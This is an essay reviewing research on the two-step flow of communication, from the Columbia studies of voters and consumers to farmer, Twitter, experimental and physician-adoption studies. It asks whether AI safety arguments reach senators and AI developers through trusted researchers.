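# Do AI safety ideas reach policymakers and developers through a few trusted researchers? The two-step flow tested

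## What is the two-step flow, and what would it mean for AI safety?

The two-step flow of communication is a hypothesis from 1940s sociology that ideas pass from the media to a minority of attentive people, and from them to the less attentive people around them. Sociologists call the attentive minority opinion leaders. The name is slightly misleading, because an opinion leader in the original studies is an ordinary person, such as a neighbour who follows politics, whom friends, relatives or workmates ask for advice on some subject. Being a celebrity or a government minister does not make someone an opinion leader in this sense.

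The hypothesis bears on how people who worry about AI should spend their time if they want to warn others, though it is not itself about AI. Suppose that a US senator, or an engineer who builds AI systems, comes to believe that AI could be very dangerous, having never given it much thought. The idea may have come from something they read, from an event such as an accident or a surprisingly capable new product, or from someone they trusted. If people get the idea from reading, anyone trying to spread a warning should write, but if they get it from people they trust, it would be better to win over a few respected researchers and let those researchers talk.

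### The belief in direct effects

Before the two-step flow, the usual theory of media influence had only one step. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call it the magic bullet theory, in which a message reaches everyone in the audience alike and has much the same effect on each person. The theory came largely from fears about First World War propaganda and from the idea that people in modern society had few ties to one another. If that idea were right, nobody would be in a position to take the second step of passing the message on to others.

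On October 30, 1938, a radio dramatisation of *The War of the Worlds* convinced part of its audience that Martians had landed, and many Americans took this as proof of the media's power. Hadley Cantril, who led a study of the panic, concluded that at least six million people had listened and at least one million had been badly frightened. But his results don't fit the magic bullet theory very well. In a survey by the broadcaster CBS, 46 percent of listeners with a grammar-school education had taken the play for news, against 28 percent of those who had been to college. Who else was in the house also mattered. One woman told her son not to be silly when he said something had come down from Mars, but she started to listen when her husband said it was true.

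### Erie County, 1940

Paul Lazarsfeld, of Columbia University, was interested in how people make decisions. With Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, he studied the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 inhabitants. They published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*.

Their interviewers called at every fourth house in May 1940, and from these visits the team chose about 3,000 people who together resembled the county in age, sex, education and a few other respects. The team then drew four matched groups of 600. One group, the main panel, answered questions every month until just after the vote in November. This let the team question voters before, during and after they made a decision, whereas an ordinary survey has to rely on their memory. Because seven interviews about politics might change how a person thinks about politics, the other three groups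 served as a check. Interviewers went back to each of them only once, in July, August or October, and the team found few differences between their answers and the main panel's.

The campaign changed few votes. About half of the voters had made up their minds by May, and only about 8 percent switched from one candidate to the other. Attention was also very uneven. In the last twelve days of the campaign, 54 percent of respondents had heard at least one political talk on the radio and 51 percent had read at least one front-page campaign story, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The most attentive people had mostly decided already, and the media barely reached the voters who were still open to persuasion.

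When interviewers asked what political communications people had recently come across, respondents mentioned talks with friends, relatives and acquaintances much more often than radio or print. The researchers hadn't planned for this, so they changed their questions during the study. To find opinion leaders, they asked respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas or been asked for political advice. People who said yes followed the campaign in the media more closely than those who said no. The researchers concluded that "ideas often flow from radio and print to the opinion leaders" and from there to less active people.

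They also had some suggestions about why a conversation might work where a broadcast fails. A friend can reach someone who ignores the campaign altogether, and can change tack when the listener resists. Agreeing with a friend is pleasant in itself. And a friend chatting about politics does not seem to be after anything, whereas everyone knows what a campaign speech is for. (This last suggestion carries over badly to AI safety, where the person doing the talking is often an advocate and the listener knows it.)

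The Erie County data supported the hypothesis less strongly than its fame suggests. Elihu Katz, who later became Lazarsfeld's student and co-author, looked back on the study in a 2018 lecture. According to Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, voters who changed their minds credited other people about as often as they credited radio or newspapers. This result is weaker than the finding that conversations came up more often, but it is more relevant, since a person can have many political conversations without changing their mind. The leaders had also identified themselves. The team had not sought out both the person who gave advice and the person who took it, so they never observed an idea travel from the radio to a leader and on to a follower. They inferred that route because leaders followed the media and followers talked to people.

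### Rovere, Decatur and Elmira

Lazarsfeld's group, by now the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia, spent the next decade trying to close this gap. Surveys made this difficult because a good sample consists of people scattered across a town who mostly don't know each other, while influence happens between people who do. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the attempts to get around this problem and judged that they had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it.

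The earliest of these studies identified influential people by asking their followers. In the autumn of 1943, the team of Robert Merton, Lazarsfeld's colleague, interviewed residents of a town he called Rovere. A national newsmagazine had commissioned the work to find out whether its readers were influential. The team asked 86 residents whom they turned to for advice on decisions such as choosing a job, educating their children or buying furniture. The residents named 379 people. Merton classed as influential the 57 who were mentioned at least four times, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary, and his team interviewed 30 of them. He published his report in *Communications Research, 1948-1949*, a collection edited by Lazarsfeld and Stanton (1949).

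This dealt with the problem of self-appointed leaders, since other people now named them. But the advice-seekers dropped out of the study once they had supplied the names, so Merton could describe influential people but not follow any particular piece of advice. Sixteen of the 30 were "locals", whose interests hardly went beyond the town. The other 14 were "cosmopolitans", who lived in Rovere but thought of themselves as part of a larger world, and who answered a vague question about the news by talking about the postwar order. Both groups had their influence almost entirely inside the town. Merton thought that influential readers, unlike others, read a newsmagazine partly to explain the world to other people, and gained standing by doing so. This is roughly the two-step flow as Lazarsfeld had imagined it, but only somewhat more than half of the influential people read newsmagazines at all.

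The Bureau's study in Decatur, Illinois, was more ambitious. Macfadden Publications, owner of the magazine *True Story*, paid $20,000 for it, and the Bureau interviewed only women because they made up most of the magazine's subscribers. The fieldwork took place in June, August and December 1945 and covered shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Interviewers asked each woman whether anyone had recently sought her opinion, whether she had recently changed her own mind and who had influenced her, and whom she trusted to help her form an opinion. They then tried to find the people she had named, so that the Bureau would, for the first time, hear from both people in a conversation.

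Sources disagree about how many women took part. Kollár (2015), in *Decatur*, gives the sample as 718 and reports that the planners aimed for about 800, or roughly one household in twenty. Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* reports that about 800 women were interviewed and that the staff questioned 718 about a proposed new section of highway. The most likely explanation is that about 800 women started and 718 were still answering in a later round. This is a guess, but it fits the study's definition of a leader. A woman had to report in two separate interviews that someone had asked her advice, or report it in one and also consider herself more sought-after than other women. Results about leaders therefore required women who had stayed in the study. Some results are based on even fewer women, such as the breakdown of shopping leaders by social status, which adds up to 673.

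The results on shopping suggested that women mostly advised their equals. Women of high social status were only slightly more likely to be leaders than women of low status (27 percent against 21 percent). The researchers could compare the status of 66 leaders with that of the women they had advised. Two thirds of these leaders had the same status as the woman they advised, and when advice crossed a status line, it went up as often as down. On public affairs, by contrast, when interviewers asked the women whom they trusted to help them form an opinion on the news, most of the people they named came from the town's top class, and fewer came from each class below.

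C. Wright Mills, who directed the fieldwork, fell out with Lazarsfeld over the study, partly over whether influence runs down through the classes or sideways within them. Part of that disagreement may depend on which question one asks. Kollár explains that the study distinguished people who had influenced a specific decision from people the women considered trustworthy experts in general. A woman asked who influenced her to switch brands of coffee will probably name a friend. If an interviewer asks whose judgement she trusts on world affairs, she has reason to name someone better informed than her friends, and in 1945 that often meant someone richer.

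The attempt to check both ends of the conversation only partly succeeded. Mills's staff could not find everyone the women had named, and the people they found could not always confirm that they had influenced anybody. Mills came to believe the tables made no sense, and Lazarsfeld fired him in 1947. The book, *Personal Influence*, appeared only in 1955, after Katz had helped finish it. The Decatur study is important in the history of the subject, but it was a messier test of the two-step flow than textbook accounts suggest.

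The group studied voting again in the 1948 presidential election, this time in Elmira, New York. Berelson had returned to Chicago in 1946 but had kept in contact with Lazarsfeld, according to NYU Libraries, and the two planned the study together. They again used a panel, with four rounds of interviews, and this time the researchers knew beforehand that political conversation was worth asking about. Their main contribution to the idea of the opinion leader was to show that few leaders were prominent. Leaders in Elmira were more interested in politics and better informed than other people, but they turned up at every level of society. Since writing about Erie County, the researchers had also discovered that the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde wrote in the 1890s that newspapers have their effect through the conversations they start.

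Katz's review also covered a study of physicians adopting a new drug, which is closer to experts' work than anything studied in Decatur. Later critics attacked the whole line of research, but one of them, Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, thought the two-step flow was probably its most influential theory.

### What makes an opinion leader

Katz summarized the results as three traits of leaders: who one is, what one knows, and whom one knows. The first is about embodying something others value or would like to be. Young women in Decatur advised older women on fashion, presumably not because they had studied it more. The second is competence. Among married women under 45 with at least two children, 38 percent were leaders on shopping, compared with between 16 and 23 percent in the other groups, which the researchers attributed to daily practice in running a household. The third covers contacts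 inside and outside the group. Women with many friends and club memberships were two and a half times as likely to be shopping leaders as the least sociable women, and Merton's cosmopolitans were interested in the world beyond the town.

In AI, these traits could easily belong to different people. A machine learning professor has the knowledge, but may know nobody in a legislature and have little in common with the people there. A senator's long-serving aide knows those people and has much in common with them, but may know little about machine learning.

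Katz also reported that opinion leaders follow the media more than other people do, but that most of them are still swayed mainly by other people. If so, many chains must have more than two steps. Mills had found the same thing in Decatur, where he needed a third category besides leaders and followers, for women who had both taken advice and given it. He called them "opinion relayers", though the study hadn't been designed to identify them. By the time of his 2018 lecture, Katz thought that two steps were probably too few, and that the roles of leader and follower were mostly interchangeable. So tracing a senator's view back to a scientist she trusts explains only part of where it came from, because somebody or something persuaded the scientist too.

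### Three separate claims about AI safety

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Most such arguments involve loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. AI safety is work that aims to prevent this. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable models. An insider is a current or former employee of one of these companies, or an outside researcher given access to its systems. Insiders can know things about a model that nobody else can check, which makes them obvious candidates for opinion leaders. But listeners also have reason to be suspicious of them, since an insider may have money in the company or a quarrel with it.

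The claim that safety ideas reach decision-makers through a few trusted people is really several claims, because an intermediary (anyone who takes an idea from its source to an audience that trusts them) can do different jobs. Transmission means telling the audience something it had not heard. Endorsement means lending one's credibility to an idea, whether or not the audience already knew it. Access means getting an idea, or the person who has it, in front of someone with the power to decide. A reporter can transmit an argument without endorsing it, a Nobel laureate can endorse one that everybody has already heard, and a lobbyist can arrange a meeting about a subject on which she has no opinion.

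If the claim about transmission is right, people who make decisions about AI should mostly have first met the risk argument in conversation with someone they trusted, who had got it from somewhere else. Emails or diaries from the time would be good evidence. It would count against the claim if the decision-maker had read a book or an article about the argument before the conversation, or had heard the argument from its author. The second case is easy to misclassify. A researcher who invents an argument and then explains it to a company founder over dinner has reached the founder directly, even if the founder trusts the researcher. In a small field, where the same people write the arguments and know the founders, much of what looks like two-step flow may be direct communication of this kind.

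Memory is a serious problem here, because people asked years later where they got an idea may name the friend and forget the article, or the reverse. The Erie County team avoided this by interviewing people every month, but that would be impractical with senators.

If endorsement matters, by contrast, the same argument should have more effect when a trusted person supports it. The cleanest test is an experiment in which people read identical text attributed to different people. Outside the laboratory, good evidence would be a legislator who had dismissed the argument but accepted it after a respected scientist did. The evidence against endorsement would be that the name made no difference to readers, that legislators changed their minds at the same time whether or not anyone they trusted had spoken, or that the endorsement came after the change of mind. The last is a real possibility, because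 the 1940 campaign mostly reinforced choices that voters had already made, and people who already lean towards an idea can look for an expert who agrees with them. So a politician sharing a view with her favourite scientist isn't enough to show that the scientist's endorsement persuaded her.

Access is in some ways the easiest claim to check, because meetings and hearings leave records. If introductions matter, people with a well-placed friend should get meetings more often than equally qualified strangers who send a polite email. If both groups get meetings equally often, introductions matter much less than advocates tend to assume. But getting a meeting is not the same as persuading anyone, and meeting records are no evidence for either of the other two claims.

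The Columbia studies barely cover access, because everyday choices such as a Decatur woman's brand of coffee did not depend on anyone arranging a meeting. Merton left access out deliberately. He studied influence through personal contact and excluded the influence people exercise through political, market and administrative decisions that affect large numbers of others. Most AI policy involves the kind of influence he excluded.

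### Where the original does not fit

Two differences between the Columbia studies and AI safety are more fundamental. One is that the original opinion leaders were peers of the people they advised: their relatives, friends and coworkers. Katz still held in 2018 that influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors. A famous computer scientist who briefs a senator is not her peer in this sense, and she probably trusts him in a different way, for his competence and perhaps his independence, without knowing him well. The closest parallel in the original data is the list of people whom women in Decatur trusted on public affairs, and that part of the data fitted the idea of advice among equals worst. A senator's peers are other senators, and an engineer's are other engineers on the same team. A strict version of the hypothesis would therefore predict that the scientist has less influence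 than a colleague who went to the briefing and talked about it afterwards.

The other difference is the audience. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied the public, and used the second step to explain how ideas reach people who pay little attention. Legislators and founders may be inattentive to AI, but they have staff who read for them, and they can usually phone the person who made an argument. In Erie County, a single odd conversation had little effect on the results from a panel of 600. The US Senate has 100 members, only some of whom will ever work on an AI bill, and the founders of frontier AI companies are fewer still. These groups are too small to average over, so most of the evidence has to come from reconstructing particular cases, and one conversation with the right person could matter more than a pattern that holds for everybody else.

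## How well has the model held up in studies of the public?

### Hearing about an idea and deciding about it

The Columbia studies did not clearly separate hearing about an idea from deciding what to think of it. Sociologists who studied farming did, because farmers often start using a new method long after they first hear about it, and an interviewer can ask about each stage.

Van den Ban (1964), in *A Revision of the Two-step Flow of Communications Hypothesis*, used this approach to test the two-step flow. Interviewers questioned 303 farmers, nearly all of those in three Dutch communities. They gave each farmer a card listing seven sources of information, including the mass media, other farmers and the local agricultural advisory officer. Each farmer chose the source that usually mattered most for first learning about a new method, then the one that usually mattered most in deciding whether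 to adopt it.

| Most important source | For first learning of a method | For deciding whether to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 75% | 4% |
| Other farmers | 11% | 51% |
| Advisory officer | 3% | 20% |
| Demonstrations and meetings | 6% | 12% |
| Salesmen, own experience, other or no answer | 5% | 14% |

(The last column adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.) Personal contacts (other farmers, advisory officers and salesmen) were the main influence on the decision for 75 percent of farmers. By coincidence, this is also the share who usually heard about new methods from the media first.

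These figures are a problem for the original hypothesis. In these communities, leaders and followers alike heard about new methods from the media and then made up their minds by talking to people. Only 33 farmers usually heard about a method from another farmer first. They had very little influence, as the hypothesis predicts, but Van den Ban thought there were too few of them to matter much. Under the hypothesis, the eleven farmers who relied mainly on the media when deciding should have been leaders, but they were not unusually influential.

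One weakness of the study is that it asked farmers what they usually did rather than how they learned about a particular method, so they had to generalise from memory. The finding about trust is stronger in the full Dutch study. *Boer en landbouwvoorlichting*, by van den Ban and Hofstee, reported that farmers did not adopt new practices without personal contact with people they could trust. These were mostly other farmers, the most influential of whom had frequent contact with advisory officers. This formed a kind of chain from officers to influential farmers to their neighbours, but it started with conversation rather than newspapers.

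News about public events seems to spread in roughly the same way. Van den Ban cites Deutschmann and Pinner's study of an American election campaign, in which more than 80 percent of the people who knew about two major events had first learned about them from the media. Conversations usually came later and had more effect on how people intended to vote, although many people who had only followed the media also changed their intentions.

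The exception is news so startling that people rush to tell each other. More than half of the population first heard about the shooting of President Kennedy from another person, then usually turned to the media to confirm it and learn more. Far fewer people first heard about Senator Robert Taft's death in 1953 from someone else. Even the Kennedy case doesn't seem to show that news depends on word of mouth, since almost everyone would have found out within hours anyway.

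### Whom people ask

The Columbia data were mixed on whether people take advice from their equals or from people above them. Van den Ban investigated this by asking each farmer to name two others he would ask for advice, two he considered good farmers, and two he talked to most often. In each community, six or seven local judges also rated every farmer's influence from 0 to 10.

When farmers in Milheeze, a community with modern farms, were asked who was a good farmer, they named someone rated about four points above themselves four times as often as they would have by choosing at random. When asked whom they talked to most, they named such people less than half as often as they would have at random. The rate for people they would ask for advice was in between.

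Van den Ban thought whom people consult depends on how badly they need the information. A farmer's income may depend on picking the right method, so he will go to someone who knows more, even though asking may lower his standing. Few people urgently need to know about a film or a candidate, so they pick up their opinions in casual conversation, mostly with people like themselves. If this is right, a legislator who has to vote on an AI bill next month will look for an expert, whereas one without a deadline will pick up a view from whoever is around.

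The explanation is plausible, but he inferred from the subject how much people needed information, rather than measuring it. The pattern is also weaker for advice than for admiration. No farmer in Milheeze named anyone from the highest category as an adviser, though few pairs of farmers were far enough apart for this to mean much.

The study also suggests that the best-informed person in a group is not always the one to win over. In Dwingeloo, a more traditional community, 49 percent of farmers said that the village had an unfavourable opinion of people who were always among the first to try new methods. There, the correlation between a farmer's contact with the advisory service and the judges' rating of his influence was only 0.28. In Milheeze, where 14 percent reported an unfavourable opinion, the correlation was 0.71.

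### Who decides what people talk about

Gitlin, writing in 1978, thought that the two-step flow ignored the media's power over what people hear about. A farmer, for example, can only ask a neighbour about a new method if he has heard that it exists. Lazarsfeld's group counted a woman in Decatur as influenced only if she had recently changed her mind, so it missed cases where the media had talked her out of changing it or had never told her about an alternative. The group also found its experts on public affairs by asking who kept up with the news, and the media had already decided what the news was. Gitlin compared this to studying how streets affect death rates during a flood, when the streets only channel the water that drowns people.

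Gitlin also objected that the theory treated buying coffee and forming a view on foreign policy as the same kind of decision, and he supported this with the group's own data. In Decatur, 58 percent of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. Of the supposed advisers whom interviewers found, 71 percent confirmed their role on shopping, but only 37 percent on public affairs. He concluded that the results on politics were entirely consistent with the old theory of direct media effects.

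The data don't fully support that conclusion. People forget conversations, so a woman who remembers none wasn't necessarily persuaded by the radio. But the figures make it harder to apply the two-step flow to politics, where the idea originated.

Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who ran research at CBS Television, made a related concession, which Gitlin quotes. Klapper thought that the media mostly reinforce opinions people already have, but that on a new subject people have no opinions to reinforce and opinion leaders are not yet ready to lead. His example was Fidel Castro, whose name probably fewer than 2 percent of Americans knew a few months before he took power. A year later Americans knew a great deal about him and held rather similar opinions, which must have come almost entirely from the media. This is an illustration, not a study. Still, the risk of losing control of AI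 was a similarly new subject for most people a few years ago, so by Klapper's argument the direct route could matter more for it than for party politics.

Katz answered Gitlin in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* (1987). He maintained that media campaigns rarely change many minds in the short run, and that it was the critics who had reduced communications research to the question of short-run persuasion. He and Lazarsfeld had warned in *Personal Influence* that the media might have much larger effects over the long run, though mostly in footnotes. Katz also rejected the comparison with a flood, because an opinion leader, unlike a street, selects what to pass on and interprets it for other people.

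But Katz granted that Gitlin had a strong point about the media's power to prevent change, though he wondered how anyone could test whether opinions would change faster without the media. He also accepted that the media affect what people think about, and suggested that people resist this influence less because it looks like information rather than persuasion. His defence therefore supports the claim that conversation affects what people decide, but leaves Gitlin's claim about the agenda largely unrefuted. Even Jensen and Neuman, who are sympathetic to Katz, complain in *The Effects of Elihu Katz* (2024) that researchers still rely too often on an "impoverished" notion of effects.

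### Do well-connected people start trends?

The Columbia group showed that some people influence their friends more than others do. They did not show that an idea spreads further if it starts with one of those people, but marketers took the two-step flow to mean that a company could start a trend by winning over a few of them. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) explored this question with computer simulations.

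In their basic model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of their contacts who must adopt an idea before they do. If the threshold is 0.3, someone with 3 contacts adopts the idea after one of them does, but someone with 10 contacts adopts it only after three of them do. Well-connected people can pass an idea on to more people, but they are also harder to convince.

Watts and Dodds built random networks of 10,000 people and made one person in each adopt. They then worked out which of that person's contacts would adopt, which of those contacts' own contacts would follow, and so on until nobody else changed. They repeated this many times with fresh networks and compared the cascades started by average people with those started by influentials, defined as the 10 percent of people who directly influenced the most others.

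The outcome depended much more on the network than on who went first. In the main simulations the average threshold was 0.18, at which a person with five contacts will follow a single adopter, since 1/5 is 0.2, but a person with six will not, since 1/6 is about 0.17. If people have very few contacts on average, almost everyone is easy to convince, but the idea soon runs out of people to reach. If they have many, hardly anyone will follow a single adopter, so the idea stops spreading at the start. Between these extremes, an idea can spread through most of the network, and almost anyone can start that spread.

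When people had three contacts on average, an influential directly influenced about twice as many people as an average person but started cascades that were barely larger. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dryness of the wood rather than on any special quality of the spark.

There were conditions under which influentials mattered more:

- In networks almost too dense for cascades to happen at all, starting with an influential increased the size of the cascade by more than their number of contacts would suggest.
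- The same was true over a wider range of networks when a few people had enormous influence. In one network where the average person influenced 3 others, the most influential person influenced 119. At the sparse end of the range, influentials in such networks started cascades more than ten times as large as average, while directly influencing only about six times as many people. Oddly, cascades in these networks were less successful overall, because the easily convinced people had fewer others to convince.

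Other changes to the model made influentials less important. When Watts and Dodds divided people into overlapping groups, as real friendships do, influentials in some tightly knit networks started smaller cascades than average people. They also tried a rule from epidemiology, in which every contact with an adopter carries a fixed chance of conversion. This rule makes well-connected people easier to convince, but influentials still started only slightly larger cascades than average people, because average people could start large ones too.

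It is unclear how well these results apply to real life. Watts and Dodds acknowledge that nobody had good data on who influences whom, and they present their results as a reason to test the importance of influentials, not as a refutation of it. For AI safety, a more serious limitation is that their threshold rule leaves out differences in trust. Every contact counts the same, so a leading expert can influence more people than a cousin who has never thought about the subject, but can't influence any one of them more strongly. The simulations therefore test whether having many contacts matters, but hardly test whether endorsement does. A random network of 10,000 people is also a poor model of a Senate committee, where an advocate can identify everyone she needs to convince.

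### One step, two steps or many

Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argue that public communication in the United States has shifted from a two-step to a one-step flow, in which communicators aim messages directly at the individuals they want to reach. They attribute this partly to technology and partly to changes in how individuals relate to society. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) similarly point out that scholars developed the two-step flow when many Americans belonged to churches, unions, parties and service organisations. People with fewer such ties presumably have fewer chances to hear from an opinion leader.

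This is a good reason not to assume that results from 1940 still hold. But sending each voter a different advertisement does not stop voters from talking about what they saw, so better targeting does not show that the second step has disappeared.

Other evidence suggests that there are usually more than two steps. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study by Brown and Reingen of how people recommended things to each other. Even in a fairly small population, 90 percent of recommendation chains went beyond one step, and 38 percent involved at least four people.

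Twitter let researchers count steps on a much larger scale, because they could see which accounts posted a link and which passed it on. Wu and colleagues (2011) found that almost half of the media content that reached ordinary users came through intermediaries, while the rest arrived directly. Most of these intermediaries were ordinary users too, though they had more connections and saw more media content than their followers. This is surprisingly close to what Lazarsfeld had in mind.

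Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, found that a far smaller share of users were directly connected to news outlets on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. They collected tweets with links to news outlets, worked out who had retweeted whom, and discarded connections that could easily have arisen by chance. They then traced the shortest route from the outlets to each of about 1.7 million users. They found that 5 percent of users were one step away from an outlet, 55 percent were two steps away and 39 percent were three.

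Serafino and colleagues also looked at who the intermediaries were in the second step. They call politicians and people affiliated with the outlets opinion leaders. Opinion leaders who were also among the 1,000 or so most influential accounts on the network made up 31 percent of connections, and other opinion leaders made up 10 percent. Other influential accounts made up 27.5 percent, and everyone else made up 31 percent.

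This result challenges the two-step model less than Serafino and colleagues suggest. Their opinion leaders are public figures, unlike the original ones. The closest match in their data to a Decatur neighbour is the ordinary user who passes news on to other ordinary users, and these users did about as much as any other group.

The 5 percent figure does not show how many people get their news directly, because someone who reads an article and retweets nothing does not appear in the data. The shortest route through a network also may not be the route that any article actually took. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of research on how diseases, beliefs and stories spread, lists missing data as a persistent problem for all such studies, partly because people also influence each other in private messages.

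Longer chains may still matter because they can carry an idea beyond the group where it started. In *Beyond Direct Retweets*, Maggioni, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) analysed a retweet network from about 4.5 million Italian tweets posted in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They generated random paths through the network. Short paths mostly stayed within one community of like-minded users, while longer paths more often reached other communities. Some communities gained a lot from this and others lost. Maggioni and colleagues stress that these are possible paths, not the observed movements of any tweet, and do not measure influence.

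### Experiments on talk and trust

Retweets are weak evidence of persuasion, because a user may retweet an article she already agreed with. An experiment can avoid this problem, and Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2018) ran one of the few randomised tests of the second step. They showed partisan television to some participants but not to others, then had participants discuss the subject in groups. People who had not watched changed their opinions after talking to people who had. The effect depended on who was in the group, particularly on whether its members all supported the same party.

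Because the researchers randomly assigned who watched and who talked to whom, the result can't be due to people choosing friends who already agree with them. The people who passed on the message were participants assigned to watch, not opinion leaders. So discussion can spread the effects of the media even when nobody in the conversation has any special standing, at least when researchers have arranged the conversation.

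Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested something closer to endorsement, over a much longer period. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. One group was assigned creators who mostly made videos about politics, and another was assigned creators who mostly covered other things but occasionally raised issues such as climate change or public health. For comparison, a third group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics, a fourth received similar policy messages by email and text, and a fifth received nothing.

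To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around the election, those with either kind of politically minded creator held more liberal policy views than those with non-political creators, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This was partly because the group with non-political creators had become more conservative. In January, the participants with politically minded creators also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more in their donations. The researchers found no effect on voter turnout, protest or other kinds of participation.

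The results about trust are the most relevant here. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and Chmel and colleagues think these creators had a much larger effect per political video. The effects were greatest among participants who trusted their creators and felt connected to them. Following creators generally changed people's views more than the emails and texts did.

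This is decent but inconclusive evidence that who delivers a message matters, and that listeners can trust someone with no particular expertise. Videos probably hold people's attention better than emails do, and the researchers could not assign trust at random, so the participants who trusted a creator may have been more inclined to agree anyway. Chmel and colleagues call creators modern-day opinion leaders, but a creator broadcasts to thousands of strangers who feel they know her, which makes her more like a radio host than a neighbour. The experiment therefore suggests that endorsement can persuade people, but it does not show much about whether ideas travel in two steps.

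### What is left of the hypothesis

By 1987, according to Katz, researchers had amended the hypothesis "in a dozen ways", for example by emphasising influence over information, talk between equals over opinion leaders, and multiple steps over two. The evidence since then mostly favours the amended version. Conversation still seems to affect what people decide, and the experiment on partisan television supports this with random assignment, which the Columbia studies lacked. Trust in the messenger probably matters too, but the evidence for that is less clear.

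The rest of the model has done worse. Among farmers and voters, information usually came directly from the media. Leaders and followers used much the same mix of sources, and the number of steps varies with the subject and with how one counts. The idea that a few well-connected people can set off a large change in opinion has the least support. An advocate would be relying on that idea if they told only the most popular person in town about a new danger and then waited for word to spread.

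## Do professionals and legislators follow trusted colleagues?

Studies of voters and farmers may be a poor guide to how senators or company founders decide. Studies of doctors and legislators are a better match. Doctors and legislators belong to small groups whose members often know each other, they make decisions that affect many other people, and, like engineers at AI companies, they receive far more information than they have time to read. News reaches such people anyway, so if the two-step flow matters for them, it is probably because colleagues help them choose which news to take seriously.

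Researchers also have better data on these groups. They have used prescription records and lists of bill sponsors to see what people actually did, and in several studies they decided at random who would hear from whom.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

In the mid-1950s James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, of Lazarsfeld's Bureau at Columbia, studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. They published their first results in 1957 and a book, *Medical Innovation*, in 1966. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The team also searched 17 months of prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. It therefore had a date for each doctor's decision and a record of who talked to whom, neither of which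 the Bureau had managed to get in Decatur.

Granovetter notes in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) that the doctors whom colleagues named most often adopted the drug substantially earlier. Among well-connected doctors, adoption sped up as more of them took up the drug, as one would expect if each new user persuades others. Among isolated doctors, a roughly constant fraction of those not yet using it adopted it each month, as if each were deciding alone. Coleman and his colleagues concluded that use of the drug had spread from doctor to doctor, a process sociologists call social contagion.

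Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, suspected that doctors who took up tetracycline in 1954 were responding to advertising rather than copying each other. They repeat Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Someone who couldn't see the rain might think they were copying each other. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, an average of two a week. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent salesmen, one of whom recalled, "We swamped them with Achromycin," using Lederle's brand name for the drug.

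The original team had asked doctors how they learned about the drug, and Van den Bulte and Lilien reconstructed the answers from the early reports:

| Source | First source of information | Last source before adopting | Most influential source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesmen | 52% | 5% | 38% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| Drug companies' periodicals | 3% | 21% | 5% |
| Journal articles | 6% | 21% | 23% |
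| Colleagues | 10% | 28% | 20% |
| Meetings | 3% | 8% | – |
| Other media | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Van den Bulte and Lilien take this to show that colleagues were not a very important source. That is clearly right about how doctors first heard of the drug, but it seems to slightly understate colleagues' role in the later stages, when they were the most common last source. The pattern resembles the one among Dutch farmers, who heard about new methods from the media and decided by talking to people, but it is much weaker, since 40 percent of doctors still got their last information from a drug company.

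Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed the original data, adding figures on advertising. For each month, they estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start. In simplified form, their model was:

log-odds of adopting this month = the doctor's characteristics + *a* × recent advertising + *b* × share of relevant colleagues who had already adopted

If *b* is positive, doctors tend to follow their colleagues. "Recent advertising" was a running total of advertising pages in three medical magazines, reduced by a quarter each month. "Relevant colleagues" had four definitions. Two used the people a doctor talked to, and two used doctors in a similar position in the network, whom he might copy for fear of losing status. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) had tested this last idea on the same data.

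With advertising left out, all four versions of the analysis showed contagion. A doctor whose relevant colleagues had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting as one whose colleagues had not. With advertising included, the effect of colleagues became statistically indistinguishable from zero in all four versions, while the effect of Lederle's advertising was clear in three and at least suggestive in the fourth.

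I would not read this as proof that advertising persuaded the doctors.

 

Every doctor had the same advertising figure in a given month, and that figure rose over much the same period as the number of adopters, so their effects are hard to separate. Within the same month, doctors whose colleagues had adopted were not detectably more likely to adopt next than doctors whose colleagues had not, which is stronger evidence against contagion than the advertising result. Two earlier teams that reanalysed the data had also found weak or insignificant effects. Once Van den Bulte and Lilien controlled for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named him did not help to predict when he adopted, so the opinion leaders seem to have adopted early because they read more.

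One weakness of the model is that it treats adoption as a single event and does not separate hearing about the drug from deciding to use it. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their method could miss colleagues' influence if advertising mainly spread awareness of the drug and colleagues had a moderate effect on the decision to use it. In the terms used for AI safety, the data count strongly against transmission by colleagues but are less informative about endorsement.

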